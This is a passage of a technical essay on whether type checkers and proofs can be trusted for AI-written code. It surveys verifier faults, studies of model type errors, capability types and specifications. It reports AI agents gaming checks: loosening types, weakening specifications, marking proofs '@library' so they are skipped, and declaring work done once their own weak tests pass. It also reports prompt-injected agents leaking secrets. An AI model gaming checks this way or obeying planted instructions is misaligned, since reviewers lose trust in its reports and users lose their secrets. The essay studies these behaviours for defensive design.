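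A judge may also favour its own work, a tendency that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures this for code by comparing verdicts with test results. It scores each verdict 1 for accepting the code or 0 for rejecting it, subtracts 1 if the code passes its tests, and averages the results. If five of ten functions pass and the judge accepts eight, its bias is 0.3. A lenient judge scores above zero on everyone's code, so favouritism shows up as a higher score on its own code than on other models' code.

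The formula also applies to a type checker paired with an AI judge. The pair can't miss more faults than its better member misses alone. A sound checker misses almost no type errors in fully typed code, so the pair also misses almost none, however unreliable the judge is. The checker always misses the minus sign in `addFee`, so the pair misses it whenever the judge does. A checker is therefore valuable mainly because it is nearly always right about one kind of fault, and less because its weaknesses differ from an AI model's.

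TypeScript's mistakes aren't fully independent of those of the AI models whose code it checks. Its unsound rules for arrays and methods suit popular JavaScript code. AI models learned from the same code, so they are likely to write the patterns that those rules let through.

### What the author can change

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to hold. For type-checked code, this includes the checker, its settings, library declarations, the compiler and the run-time system. An author who can change any of these can change what a pass means.

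| Input | What an author could do | Who must control it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Loosen a type until the error goes away | The author inside a module, the reviewer at its boundary |
| Library declarations | Declare a type that the library's code doesn't have | The library's maintainers, or a person who has read the library |
| Settings | Turn off a check or leave out a file | The reviewer |
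| Dependencies | Add a library with loose types, or change the checker's version | The reviewer, who approves each addition and version |
| The report of a pass | Report a pass for different code, or without running the checker | The reviewer, who runs the checker again |

Annotations are the hardest to keep out of the author's control, because writing code in a typed language includes writing types. A reviewer can still set the types at a module's boundary before the agent starts, such as requiring `addFee` to take a number and return one. The agent then can't remove an error by changing what `addFee` accepts. It could still use `any` inside the function to return text instead of a number, so the reviewer also needs a list of such escapes from type checking.

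The checker's report is the easiest to secure. A server outside the agent's control can run the checker on the exact version of the code that will be deployed. The script that starts the checker also has to be protected from changes by the agent, since a script that ignores the checker's result would pass everything.

Agents sometimes have good reasons to change the checker's other inputs. A new feature may need a new library, and a new folder may need a new line in the settings. Requiring a person to approve such changes would allow this work, whereas a complete ban would block it. Settings and dependency lists usually change much less often than ordinary code, so even a busy reviewer can read every change to them.

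### Java's bytecode verifier

Java's designers faced this problem in the 1990s, when browsers began to download small Java programs, called applets, and run them without asking the user. Any web page could contain an applet, so some authors would be hostile. Applets arrived as bytecode, a compiled form of Java. Yellin's *Low Level Security in Java* describes Sun Microsystems' safeguard, in which the user's machine scans any downloaded code to verify that it follows the rules before running it.

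The Java Virtual Machine Specification's *4.10 Verification of class Files* gives two reasons not to rely on the type checks that the author's compiler has normally already run. A browser that downloads a class file can't determine whether it came from a trustworthy compiler or an adversary. Even an honest author may have compiled the code against an older version of a dependency.

Leroy, in *Java bytecode verification*, lists what the verifier has to establish:

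- Every instruction receives arguments of the right types.
- The program never takes a value from an empty stack or adds one to a full stack. (The stack is the pile of values that instructions work on.)
- Every jump lands at the start of an instruction in the same method.
- The program doesn't read a register, or numbered storage slot, before storing something there.
- The program initialises each new object before using it.

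The verifier goes through each method as if running it, but with types in place of values. For a Java version of `addFee` that works with whole numbers, it would do this:

```
instruction    types on the stack afterwards
iload_0        int         // push the total
iconst_5       int, int    // push 5
iadd           int         // replace the top two items with their sum
ireturn                    // return the top item
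```

If the declared input were a piece of text, the verifier would reject the method, because the first instruction, `iload_0`, can only load an `int`.

Branches make this harder, because two paths can reach the same instruction with different types in the same register. If one path stores a card payment and the other a cash payment, the verifier treats the result as their closest shared type, perhaps "payment". If one path stores a number and the other an object, no later instruction may read that register. The verifier repeats the process until no type changes. This always ends, because each change makes a type more general, and a type can only become more general finitely many times.

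Leroy explains that checking these conditions once, when the code loads, lets the program run faster than checking them at every instruction. The virtual machine that runs the bytecode still checks array bounds and null references at run time. An applet's author supplies the bytecode and its declared types, but the user's machine holds the verifier and the standard libraries, and it checks the same code that it then runs.

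This arrangement was sound in principle, but the software had faults. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) reported a significant number of flaws in Java and two browsers that supported it. They attributed these to programming errors, unexpected interactions between browser features, and differences between the Java language and its bytecode. Three years later, a researcher at the University of Marburg found that the verifier skipped some of its checks under certain conditions. Clark (1999) reported in *Java Virtual Machine Security Flaw Revealed* that the flaw affected versions from both Sun and Netscape and let a web page take control of a visitor's computer.

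Another group of researchers wrote a verifier, called Kimera, from scratch. *Securing Java* describes the project as an attempt to make a verifier that was small, simple and able to work on its own. *Using Production Grammars in Software Testing* (Sirer and Bershad, 1999) describes how the group tested Java systems as part of this work. They extracted about 620 separate safety rules from the official specification, which described them only in prose. They also wrote a tool that generates large numbers of bytecode programs from a grammar. If two Java systems treat the same program differently, at least one of them has a fault. The tool can also produce a description of what each program should do, so testers can check one system without comparing it to another.

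*Type safety in the JVM* (Coglio and Goldberg, 2001) reports more verifier bugs, found while writing a formal specification. A program could sometimes make one type pass under another's name. The failure was in the verifier's inputs, because a rule that compares types by name gives no protection if the code's author can influence what the names refer to.

### WebAssembly's machine-checked proof

WebAssembly is a newer bytecode language that all major browsers support. As with Java, the browser must check a program's types before running it, a step called validation. The check is simpler than Java's because each block of code declares which types are on the stack at its start and end, so the checker can go through the program once instead of making repeated passes.

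WebAssembly's designers wrote its rules in mathematical notation and stated that the type system was sound, but nobody had published a proof. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, wrote one in about 11,000 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The work exposed several errors in the draft rules:

- After an error such as division by zero, a program could get stuck when it should have stopped cleanly, which made progress false.
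- The typing rules accepted a "return" instruction outside any function.
- A function provided by the browser could follow all the stated conditions and still make a well-typed program crash.

The designers corrected these errors. The official standard followed in 2019. In *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, Watt, Rao and colleagues proved the standard sound in both Isabelle and Coq, another proof checker. They also wrote type checkers and proved that these follow the rules.

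But browsers use their own checkers and compilers, which these proofs don't cover. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) calls verifying WebAssembly compilers an open question and notes that industrial versions prioritize speed over formal correctness. So even a browser that rejects every ill-typed program could mistranslate a well-typed one.

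The guarantee is also narrow. WebAssembly 1.0 has only four types of value, all numbers. Programs usually represent text by its position in memory, which is a whole number. If `addFee` takes a whole number, validation will accept a call that passes it the position of `"40"`. A type system with few types is easier to prove sound, but it rules out fewer mistakes.

### Faults in Java, Scala and Rust

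A soundness theorem can't rule out faults in the checker's own code, or in language features that the theorem's model omits.

In 2016, Amin and Tate showed that the type systems of Java and Scala are unsound, as *Kotlin's Type System is (Also) Unsound* (2024) recounts. Java lets a programmer specify bounds on a type instead of an exact type. A value whose type has suitable bounds can then serve as evidence that one type is a subtype of another. But `null`, which marks a missing value, belongs to every class type, even one that could have no real values. A program can therefore supply `null` as evidence of a false subtype relationship, and the checker will accept an invalid conversion. Java's virtual machine doesn't rely on these types, so it still catches the bad conversion at run time. Kotlin was designed to avoid Java's implicit nulls, but its type system is unsound for other reasons.

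Rust's compiler has faults too. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) studied 30 reports of the compiler accepting code that it arguably should have rejected. In 11 of them, the accepted program could cause a memory error. The compiler's developers had fixed seven of these 11 by version 1.93.0, and two of the remaining four matched faults first reported in 2015 and 2019. Most of the other 19 reports described inconsistencies, such as the compiler accepting one program and rejecting a very similar one.

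Seven of the 11 faults involved implied bounds, conditions the compiler infers about how long data stays valid. Existing formal models of Rust's borrowing rules leave these bounds out, so a proof about those models couldn't have ruled out those seven faults. The examples that Sim and colleagues print contain no `unsafe` code, so a list of unsafe blocks wouldn't reveal them.

The faults were in the compiler for an average of 1,291 days before anyone reported them. Most need a combination of features that programmers rarely use together, and the compiler gives no sign that anything is wrong. Earlier tools that generate Rust programs made the compiler crash but exposed no soundness faults. A crash is easy to detect, but detecting a false acceptance requires a way to determine that the compiler should have rejected the program. Comparing versions of the compiler seldom helps, because most of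 the faults persist across versions.

*Bonsai* (2017) describes a more targeted search for faults in a type system. The search represents large sets of programs as formulas, then looks for a program that passes the type checker but fails when run. It can find faults that random generation would miss, because such programs are scarce even among those the checker accepts.

### Rare faults and persistent authors

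A fault in a type checker can matter for AI-written code even if programmers have gone years without noticing it, because a model may try far more programs than they did or look for the fault. Suppose one attempt in a million produces a program that the checker wrongly accepts, and that attempts are independent. An agent that tries 20 versions has a 0.002% chance of producing such a program, but over a million attempts in training the chance is 63%. If the training reward depends on acceptance, the model may then learn to write more programs like it.

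Rust's test generators also tried many programs, and their failure is evidence against this worry. Most agents also have easier options than looking for a bug in the checker. In TypeScript, for example, an agent that only wants its code accepted can write `any`. Rare checker bugs matter more in a strict language where the reviewer has blocked the easier options.

A capable author doesn't have to search for soundness faults from scratch, though. Rust's developers have to discuss these faults in public to fix them, and AI models may have read those discussions. Momeu and Sen's agents found bugs in Rust libraries, which shows that AI can find related faults when asked. It doesn't show that agents exploit compiler faults in ordinary work, and none of the studies of agents' code reports a case.

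A reviewer can reduce the risk by adding a check that doesn't share the compiler's faults. Sim and colleagues ran the 11 programs with memory errors through Miri, which runs Rust code and checks for undefined behaviour, and AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector. Both tools caught all 11. Like any test, they can catch an error only if the run reaches the faulty code. An independently written type checker, like Kimera's verifier, would also check code that no test reaches.

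Fixed rules can also be corrected more precisely than an AI judge. When someone finds a fault in a rule, the developers can correct it, and a team can run the corrected checker on all the code the old version accepted. Any program that depended on the fault will then fail the check. Retraining an AI judge to catch one mistake may change its verdicts on other code.

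## What well-typed code can still get wrong

Suppose the checker has no faults, the reviewer controls its settings, and the online shop's code contains no escapes. The checker still accepts all of this:

```ts
function applyDiscount(total: number, percent: number): number {
  return total * (1 - percent);
}
applyDiscount(40, 10);            // -360

function logFailure(order: string, paymentKey: string): void {
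  sendToLogService(`Order ${order} failed, key ${paymentKey}`);
}

function deleteInvoices(customer: string): void {
  rmSync("invoices/" + customer, { recursive: true, force: true });
}
deleteInvoices("");               // deletes every customer's invoices
```

The first function takes the discount as a fraction, so passing 10 for ten percent off 40 returns -360 instead of 36. The result still has the declared type because it is a number. The second function sends the key that the shop uses to charge cards to another company's log service. The key and the order number both have type `string`, which doesn't mark the key as secret. The third function deletes files by calling `rmSync`, whose type describes its arguments and return value but not its effect on the disk. An empty customer name also passes the type check because it is a valid string.

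All three run to the end without raising even the errors that a soundness theorem allows. This weakens the case for a type checker more if type errors are a small share of the faults in AI-written code. One experiment measured that share fairly directly by removing most type errors and counting how many more programs worked.

### Forcing a model to write well-typed code

A language model writes code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check after each pick. If no continuation after that token could make the program well-typed, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

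Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton to check whether unfinished code can still be completed into a well-typed program, which an ordinary type checker can't do because it checks finished programs. The automaton reads the code character by character, keeping track of the variables declared so far and the type that the next expression needs. Every state it can reach leads to at least one complete, well-typed program, so if it has any state left after reading a piece of code, that piece can be completed into a well-typed program.

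Their example is a function that tests whether some text is a whole number:

```ts
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

CodeLlama, one of the models, continued with `, 10)`, which is a type error because `parseInt` takes a string and `num` is a number. To find out what can follow `num`, the automaton searches a graph of types linked by operations. Looking up `.toString` on a `number` leads to a function, and calling that function leads to `string`. The automaton therefore allows `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`. The search skips very complicated types, so it sometimes blocks a valid program.

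The researchers tested this on six open models with TypeScript versions of two sets of small programming tasks. Each model attempted each of the 159 HumanEval tasks four times and each of the 384 MBPP tasks once. Because the tool handles only part of TypeScript, the researchers kept any program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated the rest with it.

When the models wrote programs from a description, compile errors fell by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of tasks solved rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. The table gives the HumanEval results, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

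| Model | Programs that didn't compile, without and with the constraint | Tasks solved, without and with | Share of the original failures that didn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 → 13 | 56.6% → 58.3% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 → 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% | 8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 → 5 | 68.9% → 71.1% | 13% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% | 23% |
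| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% | 13% |

Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the six models, failed on about 130 of its 636 attempts. Only 17 of those failed to compile, so the type checker could flag 13% of the failures and accepted the other 113 or so.

The programs the checker rejected were often nearly right. Across both sets of tasks, the constraint made 21 of Qwen's rejected programs compile, and 15 of those were then correct. This repair is useful, but it means the checker was mostly catching slips, while programs based on a misunderstanding of the task had usually passed.

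In one case the constraint forced DeepSeek Coder to add the last `return` here:

```ts
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
  return 1;
}
```

The loop finds an answer whenever n is 2 or more. For smaller n it ends without returning anything, which TypeScript rejects because the function is declared to return a number. Mündler and colleagues call `return 1` a correct fallback. That is debatable, since the loop looks for divisors smaller than n, and 1 isn't smaller than 1. `return 7` would also have satisfied the type checker. The original error showed that nobody had decided what the function should do for n below 2. The forced repair removes the error without settling that question.

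### What the 94% figure measures

In *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, GitHub cites this research's finding that 94% of the compile errors in model-written code were type errors, then asks readers to imagine "94% of your failures" going away. But that figure is a share of compile errors only (the other 6% were syntax errors), and most failing programs had no compile errors.

On HumanEval, the six models produced about 1,620 failing programs. Of these, 292 didn't compile, and 259 of those had type errors, about 16% of all failures. Removing the type errors would correct a smaller share, because a program can still be wrong once its type error is gone.

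### Newer models and larger tasks

These six models are now old, and the tasks are tiny. Figures from 2026 vary a good deal with the size of the job.

*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) gave coding agents 101 real bugs in AL, the statically typed language of a Microsoft business system. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked through GitHub Copilot, 78 of its 176 failed attempts were wrong solutions and only 10 (6%) were build failures. Build failures were rare even though AL ought to be hard for the agents, which couldn't run the compiler. A February 2026 search of GitHub found only 338 openly licensed AL repositories, against 2.4 million repositories for Python. However, the median human fix was nine lines long, which leaves little room for type errors.

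*RoadmapBench* (2026) used much longer tasks, in which agents upgraded software from one version to another. Build errors, which include type mismatches, syntax errors and missing names, made up 38% of the failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A checker evidently has more errors to catch in a large change. For Claude Opus 4.6, 58% of the failures were errors in the implementation itself.

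Fixing a compile error doesn't usually make a program correct either. In *Unreliable in Practice*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 86,726 C, C++, Java and Rust programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by mostly small models for programming contest problems. In part of the study, the models were shown what had gone wrong and given up to two more tries. When the fault was a type mismatch, 7.8% of the programs then passed every test. In 58.5%, the mismatch was gone but the program still failed its tests, and in the rest the mismatch remained.

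*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reports much the same result using a different method. It uses filters to stop a model from writing TypeScript that won't compile. With the filters, one very small model, Qwen-1.5B, solved 29 of 50 tasks, up from 13. None of the other models solved more than two extra tasks, although code from most of them compiled more often.

### Bugs in human-written code

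Nsofor and Greenman summarise three studies of how many bugs in human-written code type checkers can catch. Gao and colleagues (2017) took 400 bugs from 398 JavaScript projects and added TypeScript and Flow types to see whether a checker would have caught them. Khan and colleagues did the same with mypy for 400 bugs from 210 Python projects. Both groups concluded that types could have caught at least 15% of the bugs. Xu and colleagues tested three checkers on 40 bugs from 10 Python projects. The checkers found 35% of the bugs in the original code and 72% after the researchers added types.

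Xu and colleagues' sample is a tenth of the size and comes from a handful of projects, so one unusual project could change the result substantially. They also used three checkers, which gives each bug more chances to be caught. The choice of bugs probably matters too, since crashes caused by a wrong kind of value are easier to catch than wrong totals. The jump from 35% to 72% is more informative, because the bugs and projects stayed the same and only the types changed.

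The 15% and the 16% from HumanEval measure different things, so they don't show that people and models make type errors equally often. The human bugs had already got into a project's history. When a programmer passes text to a function that needs a number, the program often crashes the first time it runs, and a study of project history would miss the mistake. The models' failures were first drafts that nobody had run. The researchers also knew that each piece of human-written code contained a bug, which a programmer adding types wouldn't know.

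The figure for human-written code may be more accurate for a coding agent's pull requests, because agents usually run their code and fix the easy type errors before submitting it.

### Faults outside the types

Well-typed code can still fail when it relies on things its types don't describe. The shop's program might read a setting that nobody has defined, or open a file that doesn't exist. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes an AI-written web application that reads four settings, including a secret database key, that no file in the project declares. TypeScript lets a program read a setting by any name. In strict mode, the code has to handle a possibly missing value or use an escape such as `!`, but the checker doesn't check whether the setting exists.

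Mothukuri and Parizi counted such faults in 336 solutions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 60 tasks from ten established Python and TypeScript projects. The prompts included varying amounts of the surrounding code. Their own tool compared each solution with the project's imports, settings, files and data definitions, and reported 67 structural failures in 42 solutions. Strict type checking found two of these failures, and tests and security scanners found none. Failures were most common in tasks that spanned several parts of a project, at about 45 per 100 solutions, compared with 13 to 16 for simpler tasks.

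The finding that 97% of the failures escape the usual checks covers only failures this tool reports, and the researchers designed the tool to check what other tools don't. They confirmed 20 of the 67 failures by hand, including all 12 undeclared settings. The largest group, with 29 failures, includes missing files, incomplete data definitions and functions that can end without returning the value they declare. Type checkers caught only two of the 29. That is odd, because TypeScript rejects functions like `largest_divisor` that can end without returning a value. Some of the 29 may be false alarms. The researchers also analysed the code before installing the libraries it uses, which may have affected the type checkers' results.

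The 20 confirmed cases are still valid evidence, since the type checkers missed all of them. Both models are old, and a newer agent that runs the whole application would probably detect some of these faults itself.

### Refinement types

The obvious reply to all this is that `number` and `string` are very weak types, and that a better type system could reject the three programs at the start. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, gives the example of a `PositiveInt`, a whole number that must be above zero. For the discount, the types could be:

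```
total   : {t : number | t ≥ 0}
percent : {p : number | 0 ≤ p ≤ 1}
result  : {r : number | 0 ≤ r ≤ total}
```

The checker now rejects `applyDiscount(40, 10)` because 10 isn't between 0 and 1. It also has to prove the condition on the result. If `percent` is between 0 and 1, so is `1 - percent`, and multiplying a total of zero or more by that gives a result between 0 and the total. Tools for refinement types usually use an automatic prover to check such conditions.

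But if the function returned `total * percent` by mistake, the customer would pay 4 instead of 36, and the checker would accept it because 4 is between 0 and 40. To exclude this mistake, the type has to require `r = total * (1 - percent)`, which repeats the body of the function. Stronger types are more useful when the requirement is simpler than the code. For example, requiring that a list come back in order with the same items in it takes one line, while a fast sorting routine takes many more.

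Dependent types go further and let a type depend on values. The essay's example is a matrix multiplication function whose type requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows.

A language without refinement types can approximate them by checking a value once and giving it a new type. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) had models do this in Scala, a statically typed language. One copy of a model writes the code, a second lists its weaknesses, and a third rewrites it using types to guard against them. In one example, a function that averages people's ages first accepted any list of whole numbers, including negative ones. The rewritten version accepted only values of type `Age`, and the code that creates an `Age` rejects anything outside 0 to 120.

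The researchers also gave three models five tasks prone to injection, in which an attacker hides commands in ordinary input. They judged one of the 15 programs written from a plain request to be safe, compared with six when the request asked for safe code that used Scala's types, and 14 with the full procedure. Two of the 15 programs written with the full procedure did not fully work, whereas all those written from a plain request did.

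The tasks were small, and the researchers judged the results by hand. It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from types, because the full procedure includes a review that lists the weaknesses, and nobody tested that review without the instruction to use types.

One of the printed solutions defines a type `Filename` and a function that creates one only from text that passes a test. But the constructor is public, so other code can write `new Filename("../../keys")` and skip the test. A reviewer who sees `Filename` in a function's inputs therefore can't conclude that the name has been checked. Making the constructor private would fix this.

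### Types that limit what code can touch

To catch the leaked key or the deleted invoices, a type has to describe what a function does while it runs, called its effects. Better descriptions of numbers and text don't help much with these errors. One way to track effects is to require a capability, a value that grants access to something such as a folder or a network connection. Code can't use the folder or connection without that value, and the types record which capabilities each function uses.

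Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply this to code that AI agents write in order to act, for instance to read files or send messages. They use an experimental feature of Scala 3. A function of type `String -> Unit` takes text, returns nothing useful and has no capabilities. A function of type `String ->{log} Unit` may also use the capability `log`. Secret data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, whose `map` method applies a function to the contents but accepts only functions without capabilities:

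```scala
val key = readClassified("payment-key.txt")
key.map(k => k.length)        // accepted
key.map(k => log.write(k))    // rejected: the function uses log
```

The first call computes the key's length and keeps the result in the wrapper. The second would write the key to a log, as `logFailure` does, so the compiler rejects it.

File access can be limited in a similar way. An agent's code can request access to one folder for the duration of one block, and the types prevent it from keeping that access after the block ends. A run-time check blocks paths outside the folder. `deleteInvoices("")` could then delete only what is in that folder, but if the folder holds every customer's invoices, the call could still delete them all.

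Such limits are useless if the code can get around them, so Odersky and colleagues compile everything the agent writes in a safe mode that bans unchecked casts and several other workarounds. Libraries can still contain unsafe code if a programmer marks them as safe and takes responsibility for it.

Two models each went through 131 trials. Most trials paired an ordinary task with a hidden instruction to reveal secrets, and in 11 the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. With the secrets in wrappers, neither model leaked any. Without wrappers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, including eight of the 11 direct requests. The restrictions had little effect on task performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of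 real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7% with typed Scala and 43.3% with the usual tool calls.

A perfect score in 131 trials would be modest evidence by itself, since a determined attacker can try more often. A stronger reason for confidence is that the rule covers every program the compiler accepts, whoever wrote it. That holds only if the compiler and the library of capabilities are correct, and only for secrets that somebody put in a wrapper. Odersky and colleagues note that an agent could also signal a secret through how long its code takes to run, and that the types don't constrain any outside program it starts. They also say that preventing wrong results is outside their aims, so the faulty discount would pass.

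### Machine-checked proofs

Ruling out wrong results requires a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification, and a proof that the code meets it. Lean and similar tools can check such proofs. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years, but models have become much better at writing proofs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes machine-checkable proofs that Claude wrote about the security of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs in the libraries.

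These proofs cover only part of a library's correctness. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they run in a single thread and the input is no larger than a set size. The library could still compute the wrong answer. Even so, ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers exploit them. Memory safety also means much the same thing for every library, so people can state it without first working out what each library is for.

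Proving that a program does its job is harder to scale, because each job needs its own specification. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification for a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program, and that verified code still has to work with unverified databases, caches and incoming JSON. The shop could prove its discount function correct and still apply it to an incorrect total from another company.

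### Who writes the specification

Having the model write the specifications would save a lot of work, but the model would then control both the code and the specification used to check it.

If a model misinterprets a request, the same mistake is likely to appear in both the types and the code it writes. Suppose a shop's staff enter discounts as whole numbers, such as 10, but the model writes a type that requires a fraction and a function that expects one. The type and the function match, so the checker reports no error between them. It can catch the mistake only if other typed code passes in the 10 and nobody suppresses the resulting error by loosening the type.

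It is also easy to accidentally write a specification that is too weak. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends testing general properties instead of single examples, and illustrates this with a test for a sorting function. The test feeds in random lists and checks that each item of the result is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. The test also needs to check that the result contains the same items as the input.

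Retrying makes weak specifications more likely, for the same reason that it makes escapes more likely. Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, had Claude Sonnet 4 add types to ten small Python functions, translate them into a language for verification, and write the specifications. An automatic prover checked each result, and the model had up to ten tries. Simple functions took 1.5 tries on average, and those with the hardest loops took 5.5. Danial and Khan found that when the model couldn't prove a complex requirement, it used the simplest specification available. It also rewrote a function that adds up a list, replacing the loop with a different version that the prover accepted. A success in this setup means that some program meets some specification, so the reviewer has to read both to check whether they are the intended ones.

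In Sternfeld and colleagues' study, the models also wrote Scala code with proofs for a verifier called Stainless, but most of it did not even compile. One exception was a factorial program with statements about its correctness. It passed because the model had labelled the functions `@library`, which makes Stainless skip them.

Tests are a weaker kind of specification, but there is larger-scale evidence about them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. The requests came from the histories of 140 Python projects, and the researchers judged the work with hidden tests based on the ones the projects' developers had written. The agents typically declared a request finished once the tests they had written themselves passed, but passing those tests barely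 lowered the chance that the work was wrong. Asking a model to review the finished code didn't help much either, since its verdicts were right 53% of the time. On average the agents completed 51% of the series. This rose to 59% when an outside check flagged each failure without details and the agents had one chance to repair it.

That check was useful because its content came from people who knew what the software was for. A reviewer can get some of the same benefit by writing the specification, or at least approving it before the agent starts coding. This is most practical for rules that apply to many programs. The general part of Odersky and colleagues' system is about 1,000 lines, which people write once, and each new area of work adds a few hundred more. A person can review those lines before any agent runs, and they then apply to everything the agents write.

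A reviewer can test a single function's specification by trying it on deliberately wrong programs. If the specification for sorting accepts a program that always returns an empty list, or the one for discounts accepts `total * percent`, it needs another condition. An AI system can generate the wrong programs and the checker can run the specification against them, but someone still has to know what the customer should pay.
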